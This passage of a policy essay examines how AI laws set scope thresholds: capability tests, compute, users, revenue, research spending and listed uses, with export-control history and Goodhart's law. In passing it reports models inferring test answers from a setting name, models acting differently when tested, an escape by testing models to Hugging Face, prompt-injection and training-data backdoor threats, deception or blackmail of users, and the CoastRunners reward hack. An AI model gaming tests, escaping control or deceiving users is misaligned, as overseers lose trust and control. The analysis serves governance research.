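OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw that it remembered. A model that remembers old flaws is dangerous to anybody who has not installed updates, but the Critical level concerns flaws that nobody knows about yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then built a private version of the test from 20 severe flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

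Two experiments on real products matched the wording most closely. Experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained control of the operating system within 12 hours.

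*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside laboratory Irregular, reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's score on FrontierCyber and found new flaws in databases, browsers and phones. But the model solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

People could disagree about whether this amounts to "many hardened real-world critical systems." A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have pointed to Irregular's result and argued that one browser and one operating system are not many. OpenAI chose the stricter reading and declared Astra Critical on September 1. Two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards and limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. An internal advisory group had advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders agreed.

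The staff weighed several imperfect tests against a vague sentence, and no single score decided the outcome. That is a sensible way to run a company's safety policy. As a rule for deciding what a law covers, it would resemble Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed limit, because another company could look at the same results and honestly reach the opposite conclusion.

### Does a test measure the danger?

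A test can give a precise score without measuring the capability it was meant to measure. The Astra system card describes two tests that OpenAI retired. In the first, models designed DNA to bind to particular proteins, and other AI models graded the designs, so a higher score might have reflected better biology or only better imitation of the graders' mistakes. The second asked which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The instructions did not give the number of correct answers, but some versions of the model inferred it from a setting whose name included "single_true".

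Difficulty is also hard to judge in advance. Irregular groups its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, yet Astra solved 39% of the Hard ones and 30% of the Medium ones. A law that set its threshold at "Hard" would have relied on a ranking that did not match this model's results.

The most realistic test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would require somebody to make one, so testers use safer substitutes. In one of OpenAI's new tests, a model predicts how well three little-studied bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of 35 mammals. Academic researchers had already done the experiment, using altered viruses that could not reproduce. OpenAI admits that the task is less directly relevant to a threat than designing a virus. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls the choice difficult. Astra's best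 score was 0.45.

A substitute like this can still be informative if it is easier than the dangerous task. OpenAI makes this argument about a similar test on a human protein, where the model already has about half of the answers to learn from. A model that does badly on the easier test is unlikely to manage the open-ended version, but a high score would be much weaker evidence that it could. A regulator could therefore reasonably end an inquiry after a low score and require further tests after a high one.

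### Leaked questions and perfect scores

The best way to prevent test questions from leaking is to keep them private. OpenAI based three of its new biology tests on unpublished laboratory results, and SRE-Bench uses 19 private programs written for the test. But outsiders cannot check a secret test for mistakes, and a company cannot tell in advance whether its model will pass one, which is a serious fault in a scope rule. A regulator could do what school examiners do and publish the syllabus, the marking scheme and old papers, but not the next paper.

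Tests also become less useful as models improve. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, another general benchmark. OpenAI has retired two tests for High capability in hacking because models had mastered them.

Researchers call this saturation, and it causes the most problems for relative definitions. If the best models of this year and last year both score 99%, no one can use the test to decide which models are a year behind. A threshold based on a fixed human standard stays useful for longer, because a model that fixes failed experiments better than most experts still has that ability after other models acquire it. TroubleshootingBench could therefore continue to mark a minimum level for some time. However, OpenAI is considering retiring it too, because no one can tell from scores near the top how far a model exceeds the experts.

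### Tools, effort and luck

A model's test score depends on the setup, so a law that relied on scores would have to specify which one to use. Astra scores 48% on TroubleshootingBench, but 63% after OpenAI adjusts for questions the model refused to answer. The lower score is closer to what a customer would get. The higher one is a better guide to what a thief could do after stealing the weights and removing the refusals.

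Anterola and colleagues warn that a threshold is "implicitly permissive" if it does not fix the amount of computation, because models keep improving on the simulated corporate network as testers allow them more tokens. They propose a common minimum: every developer would test its model on that network with 100 million tokens, the same supporting software and a number of attempts chosen in advance. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if its rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero.

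To prevent one lucky run from deciding the outcome, the test requires the lower end of a confidence interval (the range of true success rates compatible with the results) to be above zero. But with the interval used, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.3%, which is enough to pass. A regulator who wanted more evidence would have to ask for it explicitly.

The larger worry is that a test will miss a dangerous capability by chance. A model that can complete an attack 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. More attempts reduce this risk, but long ones are expensive. A law can also add a safety margin by setting its threshold well below the dangerous level, or by adopting the standard that OpenAI applied in August and requiring precautions as soon as the developer cannot rule out that level. Both approaches will impose duties on some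 models that turn out to be harmless. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and a margin can only partly allow for that.

### Results that arrive after training

OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it realised that the model might be Critical. A law that applied only after such a finding would come too late to protect the model's weights during training, or to prevent an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face.

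Developers can narrow the gap by testing unfinished versions at intervals and preparing for the next threshold in advance. This is presumably why the EU's Code calls for developers to define a level that the model has not reached. Anthropic went further in November and treated a threshold as met because of the progress it expected. But forecasts of ability are much less certain than forecasts of compute, and a developer that disliked the consequences of meeting a threshold could forecast less progress.

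Brundage and colleagues say that results also go out of date after release, sometimes within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt new reviews. If such findings determined which models a law covers, a model could move in or out of the law from one month to the next, and its developer would need a date on which each change took effect.

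### A reason to test less thoroughly

Cutting compute to escape a law usually weakens the model, but a company can stay below a test threshold without weakening its model by running a worse test, such as one that allows fewer tokens or stops after ten attempts. Companies have a reason to do this, because crossing a threshold can disrupt their work. OpenAI's own test results led to Astra's Critical status, which brought paused work, high monitoring costs and delays to the release. A company that tested less carefully might have learned less in August and continued its work.

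Competition makes this worse. Anterola and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which a company with weak or uncheckable thresholds pressures stricter rivals to match it. California's SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it sets no common minimum. In METR's comparison, only seven of the twelve policies included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

Independent testers have less reason to overlook problems, but they depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They recommend that auditors choose their own measures, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait before moving between auditing and the industry. But they consider the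 two most demanding of their four audit levels not yet feasible, and only the highest level would rule out significant deception by the company.

A legislature can remove a developer's incentive to skip a test by treating every untested model above some modest size as if it had crossed the capability threshold. The developer would then need test results to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold. It would still want low scores, so someone else would have to set the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

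## Can users, revenue or field of use stand in for risk?

Regulators can avoid disputes about compute counts and test conditions by choosing a proxy that does not require examining the model. Companies already track their users, revenue and spending, and they usually have to know what a product is for to sell it. European and American laws use all of these measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and suggests that lawmakers decide what they want a policy to achieve before they design a threshold. The choice of proxy depends heavily on that aim, because a measure that works for misleading health advice may be useless for biological weapons.

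### Ten thousand businesses or 45 million people

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act includes a model's reach among the criteria the European Commission considers when deciding whether to designate the model as having systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It can also consider the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

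The presumption covers only the model's impact on the market, so the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it. That is sensible, because a cheap model that mostly drafts customer emails could have 10,000 business customers without being dangerous. A developer can count its business customers from its records, but only after release. A business that downloads a published model may not have to register with anyone, and the annex doesn't specify how to count businesses that use the model through another firm's product.

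Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, the European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services publish their own user figures. The Commission announced on August 31, 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). By January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being and elections.

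According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed by October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well over twice the threshold. That number was never in doubt, but the Commission took time to decide whether a chatbot that writes an answer, instead of listing links, is a "search engine". It had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, and finished at the end of August. The duties will begin about 15 months after OpenAI's disclosure.

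The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that ChatGPT gained this ability when OpenAI gave it access to the web. By the time of the designation, its search function had 159.1 million users, but many more people use ChatGPT without searching. A rival chatbot that seldom searches the web could therefore have more than 45 million users and still fall outside the category.

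It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The decision does not appear to separate search from ordinary conversation. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one of these. They compare the case to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service.

One advantage of the designation is that approved researchers outside OpenAI and the Commission can request data from the company to study systemic risks and judge whether its precautions are adequate. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

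### Harms that grow with use

User numbers are a good proxy for harms that happen at a fairly steady rate per user. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million. If 159.1 million people each have ten conversations a month, this will happen about 1,600 times a month. With 100,000 users, it would happen about once a month. Advertising, political bias and emotional dependence on chatbots work in much the same way, since each extra user adds roughly the same small amount of risk.

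Wide use can also turn one fault into many simultaneous failures. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a system used by hundreds of millions of people, government agencies and businesses. An attacker might hide instructions on web pages that the system reads, or plant text in its training data that makes it malfunction when it later reads a certain phrase. The paper notes that such an attack could do dramatic harm even if the model has no innate ability to cause a catastrophe. A count of users would probably catch this risk, which a compute threshold or a test for dangerous capabilities could miss.

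User numbers are a much poorer guide to harms that one person can cause. Somebody who wants help making a biological weapon will look for a model that gives it, however obscure that model is, and a single success could be a catastrophe. User numbers would be a better guide if users were a random sample of the population. In that case, if one person in ten million wanted to make such a weapon and had the skill to benefit from a model's help, a service with 159.1 million users would have about 16 such people, and one with 10,000 users would almost certainly have none.

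A threshold of 45 million users suits the DSA, which is mostly about harms that spread through large audiences, but it would be a poor main test in a law like California's SB 53, which is about disasters from a single incident. Waiting for a product to reach that many users is also riskier when the possible harm is a disaster. A regulator can still correct a recommendation system after 45 million people have started using it, but by then someone may already have used a model to make a weapon and done the damage.

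### The $500 million condition

SB 53 uses revenue to separate "large frontier developers" from other frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to the definition reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York and Illinois also make the main duties in their laws depend on revenue.

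The revenue threshold was a concession to small companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added it, originally at $100 million, to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". The committee's later analysis (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. Under the statute, the category is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers. Revenue reasonably indicates whether a company can afford a safety team, but not how dangerous its AI is.

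A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering basic facts such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. The developer does not have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks or summarise its risk assessments. It could therefore release a model as capable as a large company's while telling the public far less about the dangers.

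The law directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Revenue does well on all three. Accountants already calculate it, and a company knows on January 1 whether it is above the threshold for the rest of the year. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by moving its sales into a subsidiary. A private company's accounts are not always public, but the state can demand them more easily than it can check a secret training run.

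A revenue threshold can miss capable developers, because revenue can arrive long after capability. A startup with revenue of $60 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028, however many frontier models it released before then. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would never meet the threshold, even if it trained the most powerful model in the world.

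A valuation test would cover that laboratory. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, describes a proposed ballot measure that would create a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies". The measure would define these companies partly by their scale, using factors such as valuation. But valuation depends on investor sentiment, so a fall in the stock market could remove a company from the law's scope even if its models hadn't changed.

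### Regulating companies by what they spend on research

The state laws apply their revenue tests only to companies that train a model above the compute threshold, so a company that never trains one has no duties, whatever its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose dropping the model threshold and basing coverage on the company's characteristics. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and suggest that lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute.

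One argument for a spending test is that companies change more slowly than models. Better algorithms reduce the compute in a training run, but a leading laboratory still spends heavily on staff and experiments. The test would therefore have covered the developer of the Claude models that advanced the frontier on less than 10^26 operations. Regardless of training compute, it would also have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models in mathematics and programming.

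A second argument is that rules about models miss many risks, because those risks do not come from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models: a highly capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two together are not. Dozens of small models working together raise a similar problem. Other risks come from the company's conduct, such as failing to vet its staff or guarding a powerful new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it.

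Some writers compare AI companies to banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because developing a drug takes years and a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Much of banking regulation therefore applies to the bank itself. AI companies constantly modify their models and the software around them, which makes them more like banks than drug companies.

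Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers often fine-tune or combine existing models, and requiring a full safety report after every minor adjustment would be unreasonable. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or deploying, and report again before any decision likely to increase capability substantially.

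A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting into several firms that each spend $900 million. Courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies, and American labor law sometimes treats several firms as one employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such evasion would be especially easy to spot in AI because so few companies are near the frontier. They estimate there are five to ten in the United States.

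A harder problem is deciding which spending counts. The sample text covers work on models trained on broad data with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reasoning at least as well as a typical person. This wording brings back some of the vagueness that a spending threshold was supposed to remove. A carmaker might spend $1 billion on self-driving software and argue that it has no such aim. A cloud company would have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost belongs to AI research. These disputes should be rare, since most companies would be far from the threshold, but research spending would be harder for outsiders to check than revenue.

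The spending figure is at least available early. A company has to budget $1 billion before spending it, so a law that includes planned spending can apply before the company trains anything. Among the proxies that don't measure the model itself, spending is the best for identifying companies at the frontier, but it is much less useful for finding dangerous models elsewhere.

### California's SB 27

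SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would put a version of this idea into law. State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the bill on December 7, 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to "very large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the last 12 months. The spending includes compute and staff pay.

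The 12-month window moves forward continuously, unlike the calendar year in SB 53. A company that began spending $100 million a month would pass $1 billion in its eleventh month, without waiting for the next January.

From April 1, 2027, SB 27 would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier research. After each change to a frontier model's weights, the company would also have to wait before using the model to automate its own AI research. During that wait, it could still sell the model to customers, test it and use it for safety work. AI rules are usually strictest when a model reaches the public, but SB 27 would place stricter limits on use inside the company, because it aims to slow recursive self-improvement, a danger that begins there. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait.

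White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide compute between safety and other research. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit how models are deployed and require more research into their risks.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but their main worry is its scope. The waiting period applies only to models above 10^25 operations, and they think a newly trained model below that line can probably already outperform a larger one that is several months old. If so, the wait would barely affect a company that used the smaller model to automate its research. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

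They also read the $1 billion condition as counting only research on models above 10^25 operations. If that is right, a company might escape the law by shifting enough of its research to smaller models. It might also leave some research to startups, which could use its newest models without waiting, and then benefit from their discoveries. Developers could also choose how to measure their compute, and independent verification of their reports would not start until October 2028.

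These loopholes come mostly from the model threshold, not the spending test. A company that spends $1 billion a year on frontier research is easy enough to recognise, but SB 27 lets it reduce the total by moving work to models the law does not count. Counting all general-purpose AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would close most of this loophole, but it would also cover some companies that spend heavily on models well behind the frontier.

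Critics often say that rules for the largest laboratories protect them from competition. Mowshowitz expects this objection to SB 27 and rejects it, because the restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That reply seems right for a cap on research, but the objection is stronger against rules that small firms must also follow.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

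The AI Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The entries under employment, for example, include systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act has separate rules for classifying AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in products such as machinery and medical devices.

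Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, which officials can find in its instructions and advertising. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows before its first sale that the law will apply. The law applies to companies of any size, from a startup with three employees to Google.

A list also suits tools built for one task because a regulator can demand meaningful tests of them. Wang and colleagues explain that such tests have a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and that other evaluators can repeat them.

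A broad list can cover trivial uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI that made a decision with a "material impact" on access to jobs or services. It defined "decision" so broadly that a business might have needed both documents before posting a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the post.

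The AI Act tries to avoid this with an exemption for minor tasks. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's grading, without replacing human judgement
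- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their reliability or performance at work. Software that only converts CVs into a standard format could therefore be exempt, while software that scores applicants would not be. The company itself decides whether its system is exempt and has to document that decision, so officials may learn of a mistake only when they ask for the document.

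A company can tell from the list that it is covered, but without technical standards it may not know how to comply. The Act's duties for listed uses were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them until standards and other support were ready, with December 2, 2027 as the latest date. For AI in regulated products, the latest date would be August 2, 2028.

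### Why the list fits chatbots badly

A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended purpose. Suppose a manager pastes fifty CVs into one and asks it to rank the applicants. The developer did not sell the chatbot for hiring, but the AI Act lists ranking applicants as a high-risk use. Under the Act, a business that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. These include technical documentation, which the manager could hardly write for a model another company built. Many managers will not realise they have taken on any duties, and officials have no easy way to find out about such uses.

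The list also depends on legislators foreseeing how people will use AI, which becomes harder as models become more general. It leaves out almost all criminal uses, such as cyberattacks, because criminals will not register them as intended purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on use make little sense when a model might deceive or blackmail its user. Such a tendency arises in training, so the developer is much better placed than the user to find it.

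A list of uses is still the natural tool for addressing discrimination in hiring and lending, but it works poorly for catastrophic risk because nobody will declare the uses that matter most.

### Internal models, open models and small firms

The table compares how the proxies work, including for three kinds of model that laws often miss.

| Proxy | When it is known | Who can check it | Models used only inside a company | Openly released models | Small firms with strong models |
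|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 business users (AI Act) | After release | The developer, from customer records | Missed | Missed if users need not register | Covered only if popular |
| 45 million monthly users (DSA) | After a service becomes popular | The service, which publishes its own count | Missed | Private copies not counted | Covered only if popular |
| $500 million revenue (SB 53) | At the end of the year | Accountants and the state | Partly covered | Covered if the developer is large | Lighter duties |
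| $1 billion research spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | When the company sets its budget | Accountants, with disputes over what counts | Covered | Covered if the developer is large | Missed |
| Listed use (AI Act) | Before sale or first use | Anyone who can see the instructions or advertising | Covered for listed uses only | Covered for listed uses only | Covered for listed uses only |

Internal use is the clearest gap in any law based on customers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so their user count would have been zero. The AI Act's list of uses closes a little of this gap, because the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for itself. It would cover an AI developer that screened job applicants with its own model, but the list does not include using that model to design its successor.

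SB 53 regulates internal use by placing duties on the company. A model used only inside the company does not trigger the public report required at release. But a large developer must explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The committee's analysis lists removing internal assessments from public disclosure among the changes that narrowed the bill. Smaller frontier developers do not have to send these summaries.

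The state could therefore learn about a dangerous internal model from a large company, but possibly three months late and only if the company had assessed the risk properly. SB 27's waiting period would restrict what the company could do with the model in the meantime. Neither measure would help with a laboratory that has little revenue and spends less than $1 billion.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer count the users or see what they do. A test based on the developer's size can still be applied at release. *SB 53 FAQs*, written when the revenue threshold was $100 million, explains that a large open-source developer has the same duties as any other large developer, including a safety policy and incident reports, while small open-source developers are exempt. But downloading the model and removing its safeguards does not make a company a frontier developer.

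Small firms with strong models are the hardest case for company-based regulation. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a rule for companies that spend $1 billion would miss most of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but think the largest developers would still need special rules because the most advanced models would bring new risks first. For everyone else, they consider strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt the controls would work without close international cooperation. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with frontier AI, and admit that they have no "very good answer" to how the law should regulate the remaining risks.

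## Why do legal proxies go out of date, and how can the law update them?

A proxy that works well when lawmakers adopt it can work badly a few years later, either because technology changes or because people respond to the rule. A fixed compute threshold, for example, exempts more capable models each year as developers find ways to train them with fewer operations. People may also design a product to fall just below a threshold. Officials can often account for new technology by changing the threshold. If people are designing around the measure, they may design around the new threshold too, and officials may have to measure something else.

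### Goodhart's law

Designing around a measure is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Legal Considerations* quotes the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure is usually informative because it has correlated with something important in the past. Once money or legal duties depend on the measure, people have a reason to change it without changing what it stood for.

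A developer could get around the EU AI Act's figure of 10,000 registered business users by selling through one large reseller. Thousands of businesses could then use the model without registering with the developer, so the count would fall even though the model reached as many businesses as before. Training compute is harder to manipulate in this way.

Regulators can make the same mistake if they start treating control of the proxy as the goal. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that lawmakers say openly when they are using a proxy, so that officials remember what it is for.

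### Governance misspecification

The paper takes its title from a problem in AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to program. The agent learned to score more by abandoning the race and driving in tight circles to collect bonuses, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

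Safety researchers distinguish between what designers want (the ideal specification), the goal they give the system (the design specification), and the goal that best describes what the system does (the revealed specification). In law, the equivalents are a rule's purpose, its text, and its effects once courts and officials apply it. Governance misspecification occurs when a rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. A proxy can fit the purpose imperfectly, as every speed limit does, without being misspecified.

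Some rules in the paper's historical cases failed because legislators guessed wrongly about the future. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 let Americans copy music at home but added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. Congress wrote detailed definitions around digital audio tape, which it expected to become common but which never caught on. The definitions excluded music stored on any object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the device because the Rio copied its files from a hard drive. The judges acknowledged that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

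The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 turned out to be too broad. One of its architects said it was aimed at "black boxes", physical devices for decoding copyrighted material, but its text banned any "technology" designed for that purpose. Pirates used free software instead of these devices, and courts then applied the ban to computer code and to links to it. This raised free speech questions that Congress had not foreseen.

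An arms control treaty failed because its wording left a loophole. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down on their target before completing a circuit. These missiles could evade the American early warning system, and they did not break the treaty because an object is not "in orbit" until it has circled the Earth once. The Soviet Union did not agree to a ban that named "fractional orbital missiles" until 1979.

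Other rules are wrong from the start. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the United States, defined an autonomous vehicle so loosely that it technically covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The paper's cases were all chosen to illustrate failure, so they are good evidence of how proxies fail but not of how often they do.

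### Two links that can break

A compute threshold is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of dangerous models are highly capable and 80% of highly capable models exceed the threshold. If highly capable models are equally likely to exceed the threshold whether or not they are dangerous, then 64% of dangerous models are both highly capable and above the threshold. The threshold may also cover a few less capable dangerous models by chance. If both shares fall to 60%, the 64% falls to 36%. When such a rule starts to miss more dangerous models, officials have to work out which proxy has failed before they can fix it.

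A fixed compute threshold tends to become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5, partly because computing became cheaper and algorithms improved. Cheaper computing lets smaller developers cross a threshold that legislators meant for the largest companies. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, calls this "scope creep". Better algorithms allow more capable models to stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

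### Supercomputers and the 195 MTOPS limit

The United States has already tried to regulate computing power by counting operations. In the 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers to countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and repeatedly had to raise the threshold.

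| Year | Speed above which controls applied, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The last figure is about 436 times the first, so the limit doubled roughly once a year. Computers made outside the United States were getting faster, so under each limit American manufacturers soon lost sales while foreign buyers could still get comparable machines elsewhere.

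By the late 1990s, raising the figure could no longer solve the problem, because engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The 1999 limit applied to individual machines, although the danger depended on the total computing power a buyer could assemble. A buyer could have imported twenty machines of 10,000 MTOPS each without restriction and linked them for a theoretical total of 200,000. The government kept the measure until 2006, when it adopted one based on weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, MTOPS stayed in use for nearly seven years after it had stopped bearing any significant relation to the purpose of the controls.

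Today's AI laws avoid this exact failure because they count all the operations used to train a model, so a developer gains nothing by spreading the work across many chips. The nearest equivalent would be a group of models that each fall below the threshold but are dangerous when they work together.

### Chips designed for the Chinese market

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that were both fast at calculation and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia modified its leading A100 and H100 chips to comply, mainly by making them exchange data more slowly. It sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800, which were still useful for training advanced models.

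On October 17, 2023, the department announced a rule prohibiting sales of both chips in China. The rule dropped the data-exchange condition that Nvidia had designed around and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. The department waived the usual 30-day wait, so the rule took effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI work, she would "control it the very next day".

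The department changed the measure as well as the number within about a year, much faster than the government had replaced MTOPS. But Nvidia had sold the modified chips legally in the meantime. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that the newer controls will go out of date too, as powerful chips become easier to buy abroad and developers need fewer of them.

### The European Commission's power to amend

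Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block it, normally within three months. The Commission can also use this power to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it does not have to rely on compute alone.

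"Shall" requires the Commission to update the threshold, but "when necessary" lets it decide when. The article also does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. To reflect the state of the art, it should presumably rise as the largest training runs grow. But the article includes "algorithmic improvements" among the developments it mentions, and these are a reason to lower the threshold.

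In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, Bertuzzi reported. The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2.

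The EU has changed other parts of the Act. Through a package called the AI Omnibus, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the Commission had proposed, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Full legislation, which is supposed to be slower, therefore changed the Act before the delegated power did.

### Rulemaking by American agencies

Congress can write a general definition into a statute and let an agency supply the details. President Biden's order used a similar arrangement, and told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions for reporting "as needed on a regular basis".

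An agency that wants to amend a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final version, and wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations* estimates that reaching the final version takes from several months to several years. For rules with large economic effects, review by a White House office typically adds several more months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it will have fallen ninefold by the time a two-year revision is complete.

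Agencies have some faster options. They can publish non-binding guidance, or issue an interim rule that takes effect immediately and collect comments afterwards, as the Commerce Department did with chips. They can also skip steps such as public comment for "good cause" if those steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Congress can shorten the procedure itself or set a deadline. But an agency that skips public comment loses feedback that often improves a rule, and people outside the agency lose some influence over it.

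### California's yearly review

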